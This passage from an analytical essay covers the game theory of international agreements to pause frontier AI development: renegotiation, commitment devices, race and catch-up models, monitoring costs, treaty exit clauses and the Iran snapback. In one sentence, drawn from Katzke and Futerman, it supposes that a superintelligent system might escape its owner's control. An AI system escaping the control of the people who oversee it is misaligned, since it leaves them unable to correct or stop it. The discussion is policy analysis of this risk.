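Money can give the lagging state a reason to insist on punishment. Suppose both states place deposits with an outsider, and a state that breaches pays the other a fine t in the next round while both return to restraint. If A breaches, it gets 3 − t in that next round and B gets 3 + t. B would lose t by cancelling the fine, even if it would gain nothing by racing alone. The fine deters A if tδ is at least 2, so when δ is 0.8, t has to be at least 2.5.

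In *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts*, Goldlücke and Kranz (2013) studied repeated games in which two players choose actions each period and can then transfer money to each other. They worked out which payoffs the players can sustain with and without renegotiation.

But if the states can pay each other, a violator can also buy its way out of the penance. In the original race, the two states together get 5 from a round of penance and 6 from a round of restraint. A would pay up to 3 to avoid the penance, and B would accept anything above 2, so they will probably settle. A's punishment is then the amount it pays. If B can extract the full 3, A is deterred when δ is at least 2/3, as before. If they settle on 2.5, δ must be at least 0.8, and if B accepts little more than 2, almost no state will be patient enough to be deterred. A treaty can avoid this bargaining by fixing the compensation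 in advance and setting it high enough to deter violations.

### Renegotiating with an agent

A state could also try to protect its threats by having an agent carry them out. Suppose A signs a contract with an agency that must cut off B's chip supply after a breach, even though this would cost A 2. If B breaches, A and the agency can cancel the contract and share the 2 they save. If they can do this in secret, B learns little from the published contract.

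Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a contract outsiders cannot observe cannot commit the person who hires an agent if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the usual problems between employer and agent, and the two must have the same preferences over income and effort. These conditions typically fail, and Katz showed that terms written for other reasons may then commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a government that cannot see how hard its inspectors work might pay them for each violation they find. The inspectors would then have their own reason to pursue B, whatever the government would prefer at the time.

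Renegotiation can stop a contract from working as a deterrent, even when the contract is public. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considered a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep production high, in order to deter a competitor from entering its market. If the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers may both do better by cutting production. If they have the same information, they renegotiate, so the contract does not deter entry. But the contract can still deter entry when one side has private information, because the two sides may be unable to agree on a cut that gives the informed side no reason to mislead the other.

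*Commitment without Reputation* reaches a similar conclusion about a wider class of games with private information. Contracts with third parties can still commit a player who moves second, but only to strategies that the parties would not later renegotiate.

A physical investment is harder to undo than a contract. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (Fulghieri and Nagarajan, 1992) contrasts spending on capital with contracts, which the parties can cancel whenever both want to. Dismantling a chip factory would therefore bind a state more firmly than a contract not to use it, but would also make the decision harder to reverse for a good reason.

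### Incentives that disappear after they have worked

Renegotiation can also weaken an agreement before anyone has breached it. In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) analysed an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries, only the result, which depends partly on luck. The employer therefore pays more for a good result. The worker dislikes the uncertain pay but tries hard to earn more.

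Once the work is done, uncertain pay can no longer motivate the worker. If the result is not yet known, the employer can offer a slightly lower but guaranteed wage, which leaves both better off. But a worker who expects this offer has no reason to try hard. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the employer therefore cannot get high effort with certainty, and that in equilibrium the worker chooses at random how hard to try.

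A treaty that relies on imperfect inspections could have the same problem. Suppose A will pay a large fine if inspectors find evidence of forbidden training, but the inspectors sometimes miss violations and sometimes report false ones. After A has decided whether to comply but before the inspection, both governments might prefer a small fixed payment to the risk of a large fine and a public dispute. If A expects this settlement, it has less reason to comply.

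The result depends on who proposes the new terms. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, notes that Ma and Matthews reached the opposite conclusion in models where the worker proposes them. A treaty might therefore do better if only the inspected state could propose a settlement, though a model of employment is weak evidence about states.

Information can cause similar trouble over a longer period. Dewatripont (1989) studied labour contracts in which the firm knows more than its workers about how profitable it is. Carrying out the contract reveals some of this information, and the parties may then find new terms that both prefer.

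### A contract that discourages offers

Courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid the parties to change a contract. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1919 that "those who make a contract, may unmake it." Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) cite this passage in *Mediated Renegotiation*, where they design a contract that leaves the parties free to renegotiate but makes it unprofitable to try.

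In their version of Fudenberg and Tirole's model, a worker who receives a new offer can secretly report it to the mechanism that runs the contract. The mechanism then makes her existing terms better or worse by a fixed amount, with equal probability, and reveals the change only to her. She accepts the offer if her existing terms have become worse and rejects it if they have become better. An employer who makes an offer therefore has an even chance of being left with a much more expensive contract. If the stakes are high enough, he makes no offer, and the worker tries hard because she expects her pay to depend on the result of her work.

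The mechanism could run as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, which is a shared record that no single party controls. Smart contracts cannot yet send private messages, so Attar and colleagues adjusted the design to have the worker secretly choose which side of the coin will improve her terms. The toss can then be public.

Unchangeable code would not by itself prevent renegotiation. Attar and colleagues point out that a smart contract often draws on outside accounts, and that the parties can force a renegotiation by emptying them. The parties could prevent this by locking up enough money at the start to cover every possible payment, but this would usually be too expensive. A treaty machine would have the same weakness if the states it was meant to punish still jointly controlled its electricity, sensors or deposits.

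The design also makes honest revision harder, because an employer who found a mistake in the contract would set off the same coin toss by offering to correct it. He could still get the change accepted by making a very generous offer, so the mechanism works much like an exit price on joint revision.

### What joint revision protects

A commitment can still have value when the parties can cancel it together. In the race, A cannot release itself from the treaty, and B will not release it for nothing if B benefits from the punishment. Penance and fines paid to the wronged state therefore still work as threats. Joint revision removes only the threats that hurt everyone, such as a permanent race or the destruction of both states' chips.

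Even those threats can survive renegotiation if the original terms keep some force afterward. Farrell and Maskin describe a rule, proposed by De Marzo, that lets any player insist on returning to the original agreement at any time. For a class of two-player games, De Marzo found that sufficiently patient players could then sustain every outcome that gives each of them more than it can guarantee itself alone. Asheim used a similar rule to explain why players might not forgive. If they agreed to cancel a punishment, either could cheat on the new deal and then demand the old terms back, so neither could trust the offer.

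The need for joint consent also gives each state a veto over what the other's citizens can change. Suppose an epidemic makes the limit on computing so harmful to A that restraint is worth only 0.5 to A, but still 3 to B. An exemption for medical research would raise A's payoff to 2.5 and lower B's to 2.8. Together the states would gain 1.8, but B can refuse, or demand almost 2 from A in return for consenting. A's voters can replace their government, but the new one will face the same veto. A would get 1 even from an open race, but it has no right to leave the agreement without B's consent.

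When every member has a veto, amendments become harder to pass as membership grows. If ten states must all agree, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, an amendment passes only about 35 per cent of the time. Majority voting makes revision easier, but a state in the minority may have to accept terms that its citizens oppose. It also lets a majority excuse an ally's breach over the victim's objection. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions suited more than two players, partly because smaller groups could renegotiate among themselves.

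### A machine that will not forgive

The case for a machine that rejects joint requests is clearest when one state lags behind. B cannot credibly punish A, and B may be unable to obtain a deposit large enough to deter A. A machine could supply the punishment by releasing both states from their limits after a breach, or by shutting down computing on which both depend. It would do so even if both asked it to stop, which in Ray's terms turns off the conversation. If the punishment left each state with 1 per round forever, A would be deterred whenever δ was at least 1/2, and the equal treaty that joint revision had ruled out would become possible again.

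A machine that rejected every joint request to change an agreement would also reject requests to correct a mistake. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that such mistakes are largely unavoidable. People who write contracts cannot foresee every circumstance, describe it precisely or prove to an enforcer that it has occurred, and designers who specify goals for an AI system have much the same difficulties. Some contracts are incomplete on purpose because the parties expect to renegotiate once they know more, which such a machine would prevent.

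Suppose that the machine wrongly detects a breach in one round in ten and then imposes the race for ever. With δ at 0.9, the treaty is worth about 2.05 per round to each state instead of 3. These errors destroy nearly half of the treaty's expected gain over the race. Both governments may know that no breach took place.

Telling the machine to accept corrections but reject forgiveness would not solve this by itself. After a real breach, A and a lagging B would both benefit from claiming that the sensors had failed. The machine would need evidence the two states could not fabricate together, or an outside body to judge the claim, and the states would then try to persuade that body.

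A less ambitious design would reject joint requests only for a fixed time. After detecting a breach, the machine would impose the race for a set number of rounds, and both states would then return to restraint. The following table assumes the states cannot interfere with the machine. The last column uses a δ of 0.9 and one false alarm per ten rounds of restraint.

| How long the punishment lasts | δ needed to deter a breach, without errors | Value of the treaty per round, with errors |
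|---|---|---|
| One round | No value below 1 is enough | Does not deter |
| Two rounds | About 0.62 | About 2.71 |
| Three rounds | About 0.54 | About 2.61 |
| For ever | 0.5 | About 2.05 |

Two or three rounds of punishment provide most of the deterrence of a permanent one and waste much less after a false alarm. During those rounds, however, people cannot stop a punishment that everyone knows is mistaken. Whether they could tolerate this depends on how long a round lasts and how much damage the race can do in that time.

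## Race models and how long restraint must bind

The race between A and B runs in rounds whose length is still unspecified. But a treaty needs an end date, or a rule for setting one, and a period during which nobody can leave, which may be much shorter than the treaty's full term.

Suppose A and B agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months, and either may leave if it gives notice and keeps complying until the notice period ends. If B needs two months to restart its program, two months' notice protects it as well in month 30 as in month 1. So a three-year agreement can protect its members from each other while binding each of them for only two months at a time. This protects them less well from the technology itself, because if the pause is meant to give researchers time to make AI safe, A defeats that purpose by leaving in month 5, even with proper notice. To serve that purpose,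 the agreement has to bind both members until the researchers have finished.

A state that leaves secretly gives no notice at all. B then has to discover the breach and restart before A's breakout time has passed:

time to detect + time to restart < breakout time

The breakout time depends on how far apart the two states are and how fast each can move. It can shrink during the pause.

### Race models without a calendar

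In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had competing developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit this model as the first formal account of a race to the bottom in AI safety. By their summary, competition and knowing too much about a rival's progress both make a catastrophe more likely. But each developer chooses only once, so the model cannot show how long a promise of restraint has to last.

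Roussel and colleagues also model a single choice between racing and pausing, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The two states' choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the technology, and how sure they are that anyone can build it. If the harm from lost control is high enough, both pause on their own. If it is low and the states are nearly level, both race. In between, in some cases each would pause if it trusted the other to, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

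*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds time to the race model. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop. Progress raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where, for two level firms, the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. A firm can stop first at that point because its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too.

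This result can fail if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, while still facing the risk from the rival's progress. Fudenberg and Koh proved that if the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster. Shorter delays rule out that equilibrium, but each firm would then rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. They also found that if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

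In this model, a firm that has stopped can never start again. The model therefore assumes the permanent commitment that a treaty has to supply, and it does not address how long the commitment needs to last.

### How long a follower takes to catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the race from the point when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leading country at full speed covers this distance in 18 months. The second half of the distance takes only about three of those months, because better AI speeds up the research. In the model, each country's computing power doubles every six months, but its research capacity doubles only once a year because extra computing brings diminishing returns.

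A second country follows six months behind. It makes progress through its own research and through ideas that leak from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + s × (gap between the two)

Here s is the share of the gap that leaks close each month. An article in Lawfare gives an example of a leak. In 2017, Google published its design for the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small lab, used the design to overtake Google.

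If the leader halts, the follower keeps gaining, but the leaks fade as there is less left to copy. With a constant research speed r and an initial gap G, the follower draws level after

catch-up time = ln(1 + sG/r) / s

In Gan's calibration, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead, so the leader could pause alone for about a year before the follower overtook it. Spending that year on safety research would cut the probability of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 per cent.

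Most of these figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. The  document gives the 18-month figure, and a 75 per cent risk from one country's full-speed development, "for the sake of example". The importance of leaks is inferred from the other numbers. A 12-month catch-up time implies that leaks supply about 80 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead is six months, 94 per cent if it is four, and 58 per cent if it is eight.

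During a mutual pause, the capability gap between the two countries' best AIs stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. A secret program that starts later therefore has more computing power and closes the gap faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Monitoring only the capabilities of each country's best AI would not reveal the shorter catch-up time.

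Better algorithms would speed this up further. Research capacity in Gan's model grows only with computing power, but the AI Futures Project expects people to keep making models more efficient to run even during a pause. If researchers also halved the computing power needed for a given advance every six months, the effect would be about the same as if computing power doubled every three months instead of six.

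### What it costs to deter a secret advance

Gan then asked whether two governments would agree to a pause and keep to it. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A government that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, like the original race between A and B.

The governments can pay for monitoring. Let m be the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover an ongoing breach, and let w be the response window, the number of months in which a discovery still helps. If restarting takes no time, w is the follower's catch-up time. The chance that inspectors miss the breach throughout the window is e^(−mw). If they find it, both countries race and get 1 each. Compliance is therefore the better choice if

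2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)),

which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. A shorter window needs more monitoring.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most about 0.056. The minimum m needed to deter a breach reaches this limit when the window is 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breach, but neither government would pay for it because it would leave each country with a payoff of 0.7, less than it would get from racing.

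Deterrence in this sense is weak. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of finding a breach in time is enough to deter cheating, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even if both countries spent everything they gained from the agreement on monitoring, inspectors would catch slightly under half of all breakouts in time. Such odds are enough for governments that care only about average payoffs. A government that feared the worst case would want much better odds and could not afford them.

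Gan used the AI system Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports having checked its output. The agreement game, at least, is simple enough to check by hand.

### Why a later date can undo the whole pause

In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the agreement stops being worthwhile barely halfway through. Both governments can work this out before they sign. If they expect the pause to collapse in month 19, complying in month 1 no longer brings the benefit of the full 36 months, while a successful breakout is as tempting as before.

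The paper does not take this step, because it solves the decision at each review date separately and does not model renewals. By its numbers, though, if the expected collapse lowered each country's gain from complying from 1.5 to 1.25, the window needed for deterrence would rise from 6.9 to 12.2 months. The follower's catch-up time is only 12 months on the first day, so the pause could not begin.

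How large that loss would be depends on how much the early months reduce the risk by themselves. In the simulations, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 27 per cent, a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 per cent, and a 36-month pause to 2.3 per cent. Most of the benefit comes early, which would help to sustain the pause through its first months. Gan also notes that the prospect of repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, since governments that expect to deal with each other for longer have more to lose.

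A shorter pause may be safer than a longer one. Suppose the pause ends after 25 months instead of 36. In month 18.9, when the follower would need 6.9 months to catch up, only 6.1 months remain, so the leader will resume work before a secret program can pass it. The same is true in every later month, because the time remaining shrinks faster than the catch-up time. Secret work could still improve the follower's position at the restart, but the game's payoffs do not include that benefit.

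The catch-up time shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so the parties could also hold it at 12 months with a treaty that stopped both countries from adding chips. Such a treaty would restrict far more of the economy, and its members would have more reasons to want it revised.

### How much the date moves

The baseline date of 18.9 months depends heavily on the inputs. Gan changed them one at a time, with these results.

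| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the game stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leaks supply 41 per cent of the follower's progress, not 81 | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing as the leader | Never |
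| Leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
| Leader's own breakout time also shrinks | 12.4 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The outcome depends heavily on how similar the two countries are and very little on the length of the takeoff. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. If the two were also equal in capability, a secret advance would immediately put the country that cheated ahead, and an agreement could work only if doing lasting harm required a long lead.

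This creates a problem for the plan that Gan set out to test. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, with a five-year pause in frontier development. According to a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Cox, one of the group's principles is to let other companies and countries catch up with the frontier, to avoid a monopoly on AI. But in Gan's model, the agreement fails sooner as the rivals become more equal. Roussel and colleagues likewise found that racing is most tempting when the two sides are level.

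The most damaging test concerns the payoffs. The game assumes a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but the risk in the underlying simulation is 80 per cent. When Gan used the simulated risks, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, because responding meant joining a race that would probably end in disaster. The threat to respond was therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter a breach. Six months of safety research reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible, but monitoring had become too expensive by month 10.4, so the agreement was supportable for only about four months.

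A machine that restarted the leader's program automatically would make the threat credible from the first day, but a false alarm could then start a race that both governments expected to end in catastrophe. The game excludes false alarms by assuming that every finding is true and public.

### What counts as a decisive lead

In the game, a country loses its strategic position once its rival passes it, but in the simulation it can recover. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. It then has nobody to copy from, and its own research is much slower than the leader's. The leader resumes in month 36 and still finishes first, in month 39.6. Gan accepts that the follower's breakout would not be decisive if only the finish mattered, and the example applies where a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

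*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines when a lead lasts. Its model tracks the gaps between two economies in technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Thousands of simulations with different assumptions produced two patterns. In one, imitation and the slow adjustment of investment wear the lead away. In the other, even a modest lead grows into dominance, because the leader's earnings pay for more hardware or because wide use of its systems supplies data that improves them.

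If the first pattern holds, a treaty can tolerate a fairly slow response to cheating. If the second holds, the response has to come early, because a follower gains much less by acting once the gap has widened, as Sytsma found. The model assumes that the systems work reliably and stay under control, so it leaves out any catastrophe the race might cause.

### Whether racing defeats itself

All of the monitoring in Gan's game exists to remove a temptation that some writers doubt informed governments would feel. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) started from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that a rival that saw itself losing would then have reason to attack before the project was complete. A system able to defeat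 a superpower would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

On this argument, a state does best to hold back if its rival does, and races only if it expects its rival to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, read to match their description, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine, so verification can be far from perfect.

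They also doubt that a commitment device could replace inspection, since no realistic penalty between states would outweigh a threat to survival. If they are right, the parties should focus on inspection, and making the device irreversible would add little.

The disagreement with Gan is more about one number than about method. Gan assumes that a country advancing alone runs a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If governments put that risk above 34 per cent and the other figures stayed the same, a successful secret advance would be worth less than compliance. The prisoner's dilemma would then become a trust dilemma, and deterrence would not require monitoring, although each side would still want to know that the other was complying.

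This would help only if governments believed the risk was higher. Roussel and colleagues argue that such beliefs are spreading and cite open letters and opinion polls, but a poll of citizens is weak evidence of how a defence ministry weighs its choices. Suspicion can also restart the race. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back, so it goes ahead.

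### How long safety work takes

If the agreement is meant to allow time for safety research, its required length depends on how quickly that research reduces the danger. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the ordinary pace cuts the risk at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. During a pause, laboratories can also speed up safety research by moving computing into it from capability research. This is why the simulated risk falls so fast in the first two years.

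Nobody has measured that rate. Gan chose it to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project that strict regulation might cut a 75 per cent risk to about 40 per cent. The group says it is highly uncertain about how hard the safety problem is. When Gan assumed a slower takeoff of 36 months, a 24-month mutual pause left a 26 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 7 per cent.

The result also depends on what happens after the leader finishes. The low figures assume that the leader's success also ends the danger from the follower, perhaps because the leader intervenes. If the follower instead continues independently until it finishes, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent. The follower's safety research then matters much more, and an agreement that lapses when the leader finishes is too short, however many months it lasts.

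Researchers might need restraint to last five years when the parties can deter cheating for only two. Cheaper monitoring or a limit on chips would narrow that gap, but making it harder to leave the agreement openly would not, because the danger in these models comes from a state that cheats while pretending to stay.

### The last period

A known end date undermines restraint before it arrives. Suppose A and B repeat the original race for a fixed number of rounds. In the last round, neither has any future restraint to lose, so both race. In the round before, each expects a race in the last round whatever it does, so neither has a reason to hold back. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both race from the start.

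This is the last-period problem, and how serious it is depends on the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, a state that expects the other to show restraint in the last round does best to do the same, so the agreement need not unravel. States also rarely know exactly when their dealings will end. If an agreement might end after any round, states give future rounds less weight, as if they were less patient, but the threat of a permanent race can still sustain the agreement if it is likely enough to continue.

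Real states can also prepare without breaking the terms, by buying chips, recruiting engineers and planning the first training run after the pause. The AI Futures Project warns that companies under a pause might generate training data early and save it for later. If each side can spend the last six months getting ready, a 36-month pause restrains them for only 30 months, and for less if each tries to start preparing before the other.

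The race that follows a pause may be very fast. In Gan's simulation, the leader that resumes in month 36 completes in 3.6 months what would have taken 18 before the pause, because it has three more years of accumulated computing power. The risk is still lower because the leader also has three more years of safety research. But the other country has much less time to react if something goes wrong, and any advantage in preparation matters more.

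Good information about a rival's progress can make the end of a race more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which verification keeps both sides calm while neither is close to a usable system. Once one side gets close, the laggard sees that it is about to lose everything and may deploy an unsafe system first. The paper proposes sharing the prize to make losing less terrible. *Racing to the Precipice* gives a similar warning about knowing too much. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency, because the firms they describe need to learn that a rival has stopped, whereas the laggard here learns that its rival is about to win.

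A pause can be most vulnerable well before its final weeks. Gan's 36-month pause is weakest in the year or so before month 31.8, the last point at which a secret program could still overtake the leader before the scheduled restart, because monitoring has by then become too expensive.

Negotiators could end the pause when a condition is met instead of on a fixed date. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Many prominent researchers signed the statement, Roussel and colleagues report. With a condition, nobody has a fixed day to prepare for, and the pause can last as long as the research takes. But somebody has to decide when the condition has been met, and a state that expects to win the next race will want them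 to decide that it has.

The parties could also set no end date and let any of them leave after a fixed notice period. The agreement would then have no last period until one of them gave notice. The notice period would become the last period, and the parties would spend it preparing to race.

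## What treaties and draft AI agreements say about leaving and amending

States ordinarily leave a treaty by giving notice. Clauses that let a state withdraw alone are widespread, according to *Exiting Treaties*, but their terms vary widely. Huikuri (2023) notes that a member of the International Monetary Fund can leave at any time, while no state could leave the Paris Agreement during its first three years. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves.

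### When a treaty has no exit clause

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. When a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 favours the states that want it to continue. A state may then leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least 12 months' notice.

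Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because of changed circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that an AI agreement might meet these conditions if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. But the change has to be unforeseen, and people who write about AI agreements already discuss both this possibility and a sudden improvement in algorithms at length. The negotiators of an AI halt could hardly claim later that such events had surprised them, so the right to leave would depend mostly on what they had written into the agreement.

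### How states have left arms treaties

Many arms treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It usually has to give notice and explain its reasons, but no court or council has to agree with them.

| Treaty | Notice | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, ending no earlier than 1936 | Japan |
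| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States, in 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after a three-year wait | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year, or longer for a state at war | Nobody |

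The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Article X requires a state to give three months' notice before withdrawing (Finke says six). North Korea gave notice in 1993 but changed its mind before the period ended. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It treated the 1993 notice as only suspended, with one day left. On that reading, a state can serve most of its notice, suspend its withdrawal, and then leave years later with almost no warning.

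Many governments never accepted the withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea in breach of the treaty. Their objections have made little practical difference. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not make it give up its program.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty without a similar dispute over procedure. The treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles and had no end date. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice, arguing that the treaty made it harder to develop defenses against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, and that the Soviet Union, the original partner, no longer existed. The limits ceased to apply six months later. Russia had no means of contesting the United States' judgment of its own interests, so the treaty lasted only as long as both governments wanted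 it.

Some states stop complying with a treaty without leaving it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. In 2023 Russia instead announced that it was suspending its participation and accused the United States of breaking the terms. A heavy penalty for formal withdrawal would make it more attractive to stop complying without withdrawing.

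A long wait can also let voters reverse a decision to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would quit the Paris Agreement, but the waiting period delayed the exit until the day after the November 2020 presidential election. The next administration rejoined within months. When Trump returned to office, he gave notice again, and the three-year wait no longer applied.

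### Evidence on notice and on the cost of leaving

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) provides the best-known data on exit clauses and connects their design to the problem an agreement is meant to solve. Koremenos and Nau argue that long notice matters most where members are tempted to take advantage of each other. Finke used their figures for 86 agreements and found that a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten of the agreements require at least that much. The NPT's three months is short by this standard, although a surprise nuclear program is more dangerous than a surprise in most other areas that treaties cover.

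*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why exit clauses might make states more willing to join. The option to leave gives a state some insurance if other members leave or conditions change, and notice protects it from sudden opportunism by other members. The second reason fits the model of the race, in which A gains nothing from an announced change of program if B has time to respond. But treaties on all subjects are a weak guide to how much notice a race requires, because that depends on how fast the parties can move.

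Leaving a treaty can have consequences even when the text sets no penalty. Averell Schmidt, a political scientist, studied withdrawals using a data set of all treaties registered with the United Nations. He argues that leaving damages a state's relations with the treaty's other members in particular, and that they ratify fewer agreements with it afterwards. France suffered this kind of damage when it left a NATO agreement on the status of forces. This is evidence that reputation matters, but the loss of a few agreements would be small compared with the benefit of a lasting lead in AI.

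### Sanctions that return by default

Negotiators can make enforcement almost automatic without a machine. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the United Nations lifted its sanctions in return. If Iran broke the deal, Western governments would want the sanctions back. But the Security Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members to impose sanctions, and Russia or China might veto them.

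The negotiators solved this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, instead of whether to reimpose them. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, a participant could report that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted, a mechanism diplomats called "snapback." Russia could no longer stop the sanctions alone, because the new resolution would need nine votes and any permanent member, including the United States, Britain and France, could veto it, even if that member had made the complaint.

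France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reports that they called Iran's violations "clear and deliberate" and pointed to sensitive sites that were no longer monitored. They had little time left to use the mechanism, which was due to expire in October. During the 30 days that followed, they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. They said Iran did not engage seriously with the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

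On 19 September South Korea, then president of the Council, put forward the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted (Mishra, 2025, *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote*). The Council rejected it, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *10,001st Meeting*). A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay (The Jerusalem Post, 2025, *UN reinstates arms embargo, other sanctions on Iran*). Six earlier resolutions came back into force on the evening of 27 September, according to a joint statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office (2025). Among other things, they require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment.

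The reversed default determined the outcome. Under the ordinary procedure, a Russian or Chinese veto would have stopped new sanctions even if all nine states that voted against continued relief had supported them. The design also allowed joint revision, since the Council could still have extended the relief if the complaining states had agreed.

Snapback failed as a deterrent, however. Iran knew about it for ten years and still let the deadline pass, and after the sanctions returned it moved to suspend its arrangement with the IAEA's inspectors. The countries that triggered snapback therefore lost some of their ability to see what Iran was doing. In an AI agreement, a penalty that ended inspections just as trust broke down could speed up the race it was meant to prevent.

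The snapback mechanism also depended on human judgment. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in 2020. According to a statement in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025), thirteen Council members denied that the American notification was valid, and the UN Secretary-General declined to act on it. Iran used a similar argument against the Europeans in 2025. bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reports Iran's claim that they had effectively abandoned the deal by their conduct and so had lost the right to invoke snapback. A machine would have needed a rule in advance for deciding who could still invoke it. If its program had counted the United States as a participant in 2020, the sanctions would have returned over the objections of almost the whole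 Council.

### Two proposals for halting AI development

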